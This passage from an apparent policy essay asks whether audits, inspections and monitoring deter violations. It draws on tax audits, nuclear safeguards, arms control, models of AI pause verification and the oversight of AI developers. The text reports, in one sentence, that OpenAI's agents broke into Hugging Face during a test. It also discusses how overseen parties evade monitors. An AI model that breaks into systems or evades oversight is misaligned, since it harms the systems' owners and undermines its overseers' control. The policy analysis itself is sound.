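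Coleman called the response mixed because some rich taxpayers became more forthcoming. In the group that received the letter, 21 percent listed extra taxable items such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13 percent of the others. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, the three academics who had advised the state on the experiment, described the result more forcefully. They write in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998) that the reported income of this group "fell sharply". According to The New Republic's *Does the Threat of an IRS Audit Affect Tax Returns?*, their later analysis found that high-income taxpayers with little opportunity to evade reported 17 percent less tax than they otherwise would have, and those with more opportunity reported 35 percent less.

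The size of these falls is doubtful, because the analysis included only 582 high-income taxpayers, roughly two-thirds of them in the comparison group. The direction is more believable, because the ranking test supports it and there is a plausible explanation. The researchers suggest that rich taxpayers see an audit as a negotiation. Slemrod (2016), in *Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, adds that these taxpayers and their accountants may treat the figure on the return as an opening bid, knowing that an auditor may not discover and punish everything.

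Suppose a taxpayer owes $50,000 and normally declares $45,000, because a much lower figure might attract an audit. Once the commissioner's letter makes an audit certain, the taxpayer no longer has that reason to avoid a lower figure. If the taxpayer and the auditor always settle halfway between the declared figure and the true one, declaring $45,000 leads to a final bill of $47,500, while declaring $35,000 leads to a bill of $42,500. Declaring $35,000 is therefore better for the taxpayer unless it brings an extra penalty of more than $5,000.

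Minnesota measured what people declared before the audits, so the rich taxpayers may have ended up paying more than usual after the audits. The letter could then have been useful to the state even though it deterred only the other taxpayers from underreporting.

Rich taxpayers may also have good reason to doubt that an audit will find everything. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* reports that random audits by the IRS, the federal tax agency, rarely detected money hidden offshore. When a taxpayer owned a private business whose profits counted as the owner's income, the auditors usually did not check whether the business had reported those profits properly. The audits did cover most people's taxable income thoroughly.

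### Denmark and the reports of third parties

A Danish experiment shows how much depends on what the tax office already knows. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them without warning. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

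According to Slemrod, the first audits found that people had failed to declare 2.2 percent of net income overall, but 14 percent of income from self-employment. Employers and other third parties report most income in Denmark directly to the tax office, so people have little opportunity to hide it. Being audited raised the chance that someone would report an increase in this kind of income the following year by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for income that nobody else reported.

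Official American estimates for 2006 show the same pattern. Taxpayers misreported as much as 56 percent of income where third parties reported little or none of it, 8 to 11 percent where third parties reported some or much of it, and about 1 percent of wages, which employers both report and withhold tax from. Honesty can't vary that much between kinds of income in the same population, so the difference must come mostly from opportunity and the risk of detection.

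The threatening letters went only to employees, who had a month to correct returns that the tax office had already filled in. A letter raised the share who corrected their income upwards by about 1.5 percentage points. The letter threatening a 50 percent chance of an audit raised it by 1.1 points, and the 100 percent letter raised it by another 0.9. Slemrod concludes that the 100 percent threat had little more effect than the 50 percent one, but these figures, from the same review, suggest that doubling the stated chance of an audit nearly doubled the response.

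The Danish experiment sent no letters to the self-employed, so it cannot confirm or refute the strange response of Minnesota's rich. It does help explain why an audit worries some people more than others. Auditors already have the right income figure for a Danish employee, but they have to find it for someone who owns several companies.

Threats are also much cheaper than audits. In a trial by Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024), some taxpayers who had claimed large deductions had an audit by post, and others received a letter encouraging them to reconsider their claims. Both groups claimed less in that year and the next. An audit reduced deductions about five times as much as a letter, but also cost about five times as much. The letters might lose their effect if people learned that no audit followed, as the U-boat crews learned about the scarecrow patrol.

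There is little evidence on how companies respond to such letters. In one experiment that Slemrod describes, Slovenia's tax authority told small accounting firms that their next return had a 10 percent chance of an audit. Their reported income rose by about 10 percentage points more than that of firms the authority had not contacted. The experiment included only 142 firms, so the difference could have been due to chance.

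### From many small offenders to a few large companies

Where enforcement worked, people usually knew about it in advance and had reason to think it would catch them. Hardly anyone noticed the extra patrols in Kansas City. Minnesota's letter told everybody who received it about the enforcement, but rich taxpayers who expected to out-argue the auditor probably didn't think they would be caught. The fixed checkpoints in Rajasthan and the part-time pollution monitors failed because drivers could take another road and polluters could pollute on another day.

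Researchers have tested the fear of penalties less, because most of their experiments changed the chance of detection and left the penalty alone. In one exception, an Argentine city reminded residents of the penalties for not paying a property tax. Slemrod reports that this raised the share who paid by five percentage points, from about 40 percent. The penalties for breaking an AI law would be much larger, but so would the gains from breaking it.

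A leading AI developer has more in common with Minnesota's rich taxpayers than with a driver or a burglar. It has expert advisers, knows more about its own models than an auditor does, and can influence what the audit covers. A developer who sees an audit as a negotiation may begin by disclosing as little as it can defend. A stronger warning will not change that, but information from a third party might. For instance, if cloud providers reported how much computing power a developer had used, an auditor could compare their records with the developer's account, as the Danish tax office does with wages.

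Slemrod doubts that the usual theory of deterrence fits big companies. An individual may obey the law out of fear of an unlucky outcome, but a large public company should arguably break a rule whenever doing so is profitable on average. Concern for its reputation might restrain it, but some investors may see a company that risks trouble with the authorities as well run.

The small number of developers changes what counts as success. A 15 percent fall in crime is a good result in central Washington, where no single offender accounts for much of the harm. If four of the five leading AI developers responded to audits and the fifth did not, average behaviour would improve greatly, but the fifth's model could still cause a disaster. An experiment on five companies would also be too small to produce reliable statistics, so regulators will have to rely on evidence from other fields for some time.

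There are also few enough leading AI companies that a regulator could keep inspectors inside all of them all year. By contrast, no city can station an officer on every corner, and Minnesota could not audit all of its taxpayers. Constant inspection would leave no unmonitored days like the ones Zou studied, so companies seeking to avoid oversight would have to look for unmonitored places instead, such as a subsidiary abroad.

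## Inspecting states: arms control and models of an AI pause

If an AI company locks out its inspectors, a government can fine it, shut it down or send in the police. Nobody can do that to another government without risking a war. A state can refuse inspectors, expel them or leave the treaty that let them in. It can build in secret on land its army guards. It can put up with penalties that would ruin a company, and retaliate against whoever imposes them. By the expected-penalty rule, a state that wants a weapon badly enough will go ahead even if it is sure that others will find out.

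Nuclear safeguards offer half a century of evidence on whether inspection deters states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to these checks by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

The standard IAEA safeguards agreement aims to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons in good time, and to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. But the IAEA has written that this risk matters "in very few cases, if any". Most of the countries its inspectors visit don't want a bomb. In those countries, inspections mainly reassure neighbours, who might otherwise build bombs of their own out of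 distrust.

### Iraq's other buildings

Iraq joined the treaty and let inspectors into Tuwaitha, its nuclear research centre south of Baghdad. According to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American government laboratory PNNL, every part of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, but inspectors could visit only four places there before the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site.

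The rules favoured the inspected state. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes a rule that told the agency to keep inspections to the minimum it needed, and notes that states approve the inspectors who visit them. Inspectors also had to ignore the press. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* describes how they gave Iraq no extra scrutiny after reports that it was smuggling nuclear equipment, or after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981.

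Inspection may have deterred Iraq for a time from using the material it covered. For years Iraq did not use the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel, which inspectors counted, for weapons, and it spent heavily on ways to enrich its own. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make a bomb from the inspected uranium, but the Gulf War interrupted the work. If the risk of early detection had deterred Iraq before then, it no longer did once the country's leaders were in a hurry.

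An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, later gave IAEA inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA argues that these powers would have let it prevent most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. The limit of four places makes this argument plausible, even though an agency has an obvious reason to blame a failure on its lack of powers.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea built a nuclear bomb even though inspectors caught it cheating early. Soon after inspections began in 1992, laboratory tests showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA asked to examine two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later reversed that decision, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production and let inspectors monitor the frozen plant in return for fuel oil and a promise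 of new reactors.

That bargain collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another way to make a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Detection had worked, but the consequences were too weak. North Korea was already poor and isolated, and other governments were reluctant to use force because its artillery could reach Seoul.

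In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its work on weapon design in 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the revelation. If they were right, exposure changed Iran's behavior. But the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and fear of a similar invasion could also have led Iran to stop.

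Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its uranium enrichment, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. Iran then broke the limits while inspectors were watching, enriched uranium to near weapons grade, and reduced the inspectors' access in 2021. It probably wanted its rivals to see these violations, to pressure them into lifting sanctions. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

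Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds "scant evidence" that the agency has ever prevented a diversion in time. That fairly describes the famous cases, but those are mostly failures. A government that considers diverting plutonium but decides inspectors would notice has no reason to tell anyone. The agency may therefore never learn that it deterred a diversion, just as the crew of HMS Ramillies didn't know what they had prevented.

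### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, largely behind Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

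The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence that a ban without inspection does not deter a determined state. It is weaker evidence that inspection would have stopped the programme, because a laboratory can grow anthrax for a vaccine or for a bomb with much the same equipment. When British and American experts visited several Soviet laboratories in 1991, their hosts obstructed them and denied everything.

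Inspections might also have reassured the Soviets that the United States was complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its offensive programme in 1969, but it had no inspection system to prove it.

### Restraint under inspection

Three countries gave up nuclear weapons programmes around the time inspectors examined them. South Africa took apart its six bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed in 1993 what it had done, after which inspectors checked its account. Libya renounced its programme in December 2003 and let foreign experts remove the equipment. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them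 once other countries lifted their sanctions.

It is hard to say how much of this the inspectors caused. South Africa had made its decision before they came, when a war on its borders was ending and its white minority government was preparing to give up power. Libya was under sanctions and had watched the invasion of Iraq, and the United States and Britain had just intercepted a shipment of its centrifuge parts. Iraq had lost a war and faced sanctions and air strikes as well as inspections. Kelley (2023) adds that none of the three cases involved normal inspections. The inspectors worked under very different mandates, with different tools.

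Governments that mean to comply are also more willing to admit inspectors, which makes inspection look more effective than it is. A third factor can also lead a government both to admit inspectors and to comply. New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes how uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control possible. A new leader may also want fewer weapons regardless of who is checking. Nobody can assign inspectors to countries at random, as Minnesota did with its audit letters to taxpayers.

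### Openness that helps an enemy

Iraq's restraint did not prevent the 2003 invasion, because Iraq never let inspectors see enough to convince the United States. Coe and Vaynman explain this as a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see can also help an enemy attack.

They express the first requirement in a model of a state that could secretly build a weapon. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, a deal holds if

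[s + d × (1 − s)] × V ≥ s × W − k

Here s is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, and d is the chance that a rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. V is the most the deal can offer the state over having no deal, W is the gain from having the weapon over having no deal, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss, since the state loses the deal if the rival detects the work, or if the work succeeds and everyone learns of it.

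Suppose V is 10, W is 50 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10 percent chance of success, the deal needs a detection chance of at least 33 percent. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the deal needs a detection chance of at least 88 percent. States that can build a weapon quickly therefore need much closer inspection.

The second requirement sets an upper limit on inspection. Suppose inspections good enough to have a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating would also show the rival how to win a war. The first of these deals could still work, but the second could not work at any level of inspection. In the model, if inspections revealed only cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon.

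Iraq feared inspection for good reason. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Saddam was hiding weapons.

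By contrast, the Washington and London naval treaties limited battleships for over a decade after the First World War without any inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and American officials considered it "easy to count and difficult to hide". Battleships' size, which later let Lütjens recognise Ramillies from far away, also made them one of the few weapons that great powers could agree to limit.

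The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and only inspectors could have tracked what it was making. Britain refused inspections partly because its military stocks were dangerously low. It had promised to defend France and did not want the French to find out how little it could do to keep that promise.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave access to far fewer places. At one factory that also made permitted missiles, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without learning how the permitted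 ones worked. Some violations might have gone undetected, but both sides thought they would detect enough.

### Strength that works only while hidden

Visibility can also fail because the watching state has secrets to protect. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses military capabilities that stop working once an enemy learns about them. For example, a way of disabling missiles through a software flaw is useless once the enemy fixes the flaw.

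In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. Announcing this might have deterred the Soviet Union, but American leaders kept it secret because the Soviets could have responded by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability.

Green and Long advise governments to hide a capability if it is hard to replace and easy to counter, and to consider revealing it if the rival would be slow to respond. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released recordings of the forces' radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying. The recordings showed that the United States could listen in, but it had other ways to do so, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to change their procedures quickly.

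A government can sometimes reveal what it can do without revealing how. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Lojack similarly deterred car thieves who knew that trackers existed but not which cars had them. This kind of partial disclosure is hard to do well, because a rival may dismiss a claim that comes without proof.

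People can also misjudge strength that is on display. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships looked weak because they kept better missiles out of sight. Ramillies did not have this problem, because the Germans knew what a 15-inch gun could do and had no easy way to counter it.

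Intelligence about secret AI projects is closer to submarine tracking. If a government found a hidden data centre through its electricity use and announced how it had done so, the next hidden data centre would have its own generators. Keeping the method secret might catch more projects but deter fewer. The government might also hesitate to accuse a violator, because the evidence could expose the source.

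### Checking an AI agreement

An agreement to stop or slow AI development would have to cover some things that are as visible as battleships, such as the largest data centres, which hold many thousands of specialised chips and use enormous amounts of power. It would also have to cover research, which is much easier to hide because ideas can come from a few people with a few machines. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states also don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology, and AI has many such uses.

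*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check a ban on some kinds of AI research. About half of the new methods behind two prominent models used no more computing power than eight high-end chips can supply, and Scher knows of no way to find every such group of chips in the world. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so to compete at the frontier, a secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

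Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which rely on people. These include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and sting operations that offer researchers illegal work. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies could watch many of them. Watching researchers will help less as AI systems take over the research, because copies of a program are harder to find than people.

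Governments could also station auditors permanently in organisations that have declared their work, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978, or have an AI system read the organisations' code and report only violations. For undeclared sites, Scher suggests international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none has ever used this right, and it deters little if governments expect that nobody will invoke it.

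Chips themselves might do some of the checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The processor could certify that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing power, without disclosing anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the chip would erase its secret keys and could destroy itself. This would do for data centres roughly what the factory sensor did for missiles. But the design has to withstand tampering by governments, no finished version exists, and it would cover only chips that carry it.

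### How much monitoring would deter a secret breakout?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much monitoring an AI pause between two rival countries would need. One country leads and the other is six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning the leader's methods and has less to learn as the gap closes. Those 12 months are the response window, the time the leader has to discover a secret advance and restart its own programme before losing its lead.

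Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do:

- C = 2.5 if both keep to the pause
- T = 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond
- R = 1.0 if both race

Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that a cheating country escapes detection throughout a window of w months is e^(−m × w). If it escapes it gets T, and if not, the other country restarts and both get R. Cheating does not pay if

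e^(−m × w) × T + (1 − e^(−m × w)) × R ≤ C

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

With these payoffs the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. Dividing by 12 months gives 0.032 detections a month, or an average wait of 31 months. The chance of detection within the window is only 32 percent, but that is enough to remove the gain from cheating. A country that cheats expects 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, which is about 2.5, the same as from cooperating.

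A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. This is a serious weakness if leaders misjudge the odds or care more about winning than the model assumes. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

The two countries might refuse to pay for that. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 × m, where m is the number of detections a month, and each gains 1.5 from a pause over a race. They will accept at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, detections a month. At that rate, a secret advance would still have about a 51 percent chance of success.

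The window also shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause can catch up faster, even though the gap between its AI and the leader's has not narrowed.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Detections needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
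| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, would have the United States and China pause for five years.

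Closer rivals have less time to react. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the pause could not begin. If the two countries were level, any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead. A pause could then work only if a small lead were not decisive. If winning required a 12-month lead, cooperation would last until month 12.4.

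Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, and committing both countries to the same safety research would extend it to month 25.5. Slow reactions would shorten cooperation, which would end at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme.

All these dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed. No evidence shows how much either government values survival or control over AI, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. A modest change can overturn the result. If T were 5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, deterrence would need a 62.5 percent chance of detection, and the countries would refuse it from the first day. The finding that the time to react can shrink while the visible gap stays the same depends less on the assumed payoffs.

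The model also assumes that a country will respond when it catches the other cheating. Gan tests this with a scenario in which a race is far more dangerous, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable, but cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

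Political reluctance could have the same effect as fear. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, complains that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiations. Better monitoring will not deter a rival that expects this. Gan's model also leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, since its monitoring costs money but reveals no military secrets.

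### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that can start without a treaty. They expect that if one country tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

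Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden attacks that spoil a model's training. If those failed, a rival could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and very expensive to bury. To keep the threat from starting a war, they want countries to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities. The threat would also give each country a reason to accept inspections, which could show that a data centre was only running ordinary services.

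This is mostly deterrence by denial. The threat has to be believable, though, and this raises the problem that Green and Long describe. A hidden route into a rival's data centre is valuable only until the rival learns of it. Missiles are easier to reveal, but using them against a nuclear power would be far more dangerous.

Hendrycks answered the critics with a colleague, Adam Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe several objections:

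- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.
- Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.
- David Abecassis warns that once AI systems develop their own successors, they might improve within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react.
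- Jason Ross Arnold points out that countries cannot see each other's progress well, so a sudden advance might catch them by surprise.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one, and that most forecasts expect this to take months or years. They say the race itself creates the danger of attacking too early on poor information, and that inspections and clearer warnings would reduce that danger. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no country has used a cyberattack to shut down the US power grid. That example is weak, because rivals might have left the grid alone for other reasons.

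In answer to Rehman and colleagues, they suppose for the sake of argument that a country pursues superintelligence regardless of the consequences. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it would reveal its intentions. They don't believe a country expecting this response would go ahead, so they conclude that the threat does deter. But the spending and exposure they describe would only slow a determined country. With world dominance as the prize, even a small chance of success might seem worth it.

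Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war under such a system as high. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. Their main concern, which does not depend on that position, is that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and interfere. They think rivals can probably see enough for now, because training the best models takes many thousands of chips. If researchers learned to train them with far fewer chips, a government could no longer be sure which projects to threaten.

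## AI developers under audit and inspection

Governments have much more power over companies than over each other. But it is hard to tell whether that power has changed how AI companies behave, because many of the changes they have announced came after something went wrong.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer by itself. In August OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI was correcting a failure that had already happened. Oversight would have worked as a deterrent if OpenAI had contained the agents better before the test because it expected somebody to check.

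A change is better evidence of deterrence when a company makes it before anyone finds fault with the company. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of AI companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. These frameworks describe how a company will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous. That year, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect and California passed its transparency law, so some companies may have acted because they expected enforcement.

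But publishing a framework is one of the easiest ways to respond to a new law, and a company can rewrite it later. Anthropic's latest framework drops an earlier commitment to slow or stop development if the company couldn't show that the risk was acceptable, regardless of what competitors did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including this one. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility.

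### What overseers can see and impose

The table shows the main powers of four kinds of overseer at the end of 2026.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing, though it may publish its findings |
| State of California | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
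| US federal government | Models up to 30 days before release, if the company agrees | Export controls, which can take a model off the market |
| European Commission | Company documents and the model itself | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on selling a model |

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to see much more than they do now, including the inner workings of models and how companies train them and allocate computing power. Auditors would also read records of safety decisions and interview staff. They would look for deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, weak information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. The paper recommends the lowest of its four levels of assurance for frontier AI in general, and the second level soon for the most advanced companies. At the second level, auditors would examine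 the company as a whole and rely less on what it tells them.

An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to expire once the conditions it depends on no longer hold, and want software to monitor the parts of a system that change fastest.

Auditors could not punish a company, but their findings could cost it money. Under the proposal, governments would require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and would make frontier AI companies carry insurance against AI risks. A developer with a bad audit might lose a contract or pay more for insurance. The proposal also includes a body to oversee the auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories could.

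California's SB 53 gives the state some information about what happens inside AI companies. Large developers must send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and they may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. But the fines are very small. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's sales for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion. The fear of bad publicity or a whistleblower probably deters companies more than the fines do.

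A company also breaks the California law if it fails to follow its own published framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework for regulators, and that this one makes no binding commitments about models used only by its own staff. Minnesota's rich taxpayers may have reasoned similarly when they declared less income knowing they would be audited.

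New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. In Massachusetts, the state Senate has voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The requirement is part of an economic development bill, and the House version leaves it out (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). The bill will lapse if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027.

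Developers have some reason to doubt that state AI laws will last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered several federal agencies to act against them, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. A company that expects a law to disappear has less reason to spend money on complying with it.

### Early access for the US government

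On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the order still created a government benchmark for judging when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need.

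Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the controls a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July.

On 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", since OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration approved a wider release in early July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The Center is critical of Trump, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) came to much the same conclusion.

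OpenAI gave up a planned launch two weeks after its competitor Anthropic lost access to the market, although nobody had accused OpenAI of breaking a rule. This is the clearest sign so far that oversight has deterred an AI developer. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI was already briefing officials about its plans and might have agreed anyway to the request to give up the launch.

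Whether the government deterred anything dangerous is less clear. OpenAI briefly released a model to fewer people, but that doesn't mean it improved the model's safeguards. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but has not published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the framework covers and who has seen it. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't learn from it what to fix, even if it learns to ask for permission.

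Developers may also draw the wrong lesson from Anthropic's treatment. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. If other companies believe that this fight explains the export controls, they will try harder to avoid offending the administration without being more careful with their models.

### What a European fine is worth

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The largest possible fine is 3 percent of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If that company thinks there is a 10 percent chance of the largest fine, the expected penalty is €30 million.

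Suppose that the company could release a model a month early by skipping some of its safety tests. Its sales average about €833 million a month. If the month's lead brings in more than €30 million in extra profit, under 4 percent of a month's sales, the company gains on average by breaking the rules. If the lead is worth €100 million, the chance of the largest fine would have to be at least 33 percent to deter the company. If it is worth more than €300 million, even the certainty of the largest fine would not deter it.

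Losing access to the market would cost much more. Under the Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a quarter of the company's sales were in the EU and it had to stop selling there for six months, it would lose €1.25 billion in sales.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Chance needed to cancel a €100 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
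| Largest fine | €300 million | €30 million | 33% |
| Six months out of the EU market | €1.25 billion | €125 million | 8% |
| Both | €1.55 billion | €155 million | 6.5% |

The second row overstates the loss of profit, because a company that sells less also spends less on running its models. But some customers would move to a competitor and not come back. The Commission would probably hesitate to take a popular model away from European businesses, so companies may consider a ban less likely than a fine.

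The limit on fines also depends on when the Commission decides. Article 101 of the Act refers to turnover in "the preceding financial year". In EU competition law, nearly the same words normally mean the last full year before the decision, not the year before the offence. If the Commission interprets the AI Act in the same way, the maximum fine for a fast-growing company will rise during the investigation. The next table follows a company that breaks the rules in year 2.

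| Year of decision | Turnover that year | Turnover the year before | Largest fine | Fine as a share of that year's turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €10 billion | €2 billion | €60 million | 0.6% |
| 3 | €30 billion | €10 billion | €300 million | 1% |
| 4 | €60 billion | €30 billion | €900 million | 1.5% |

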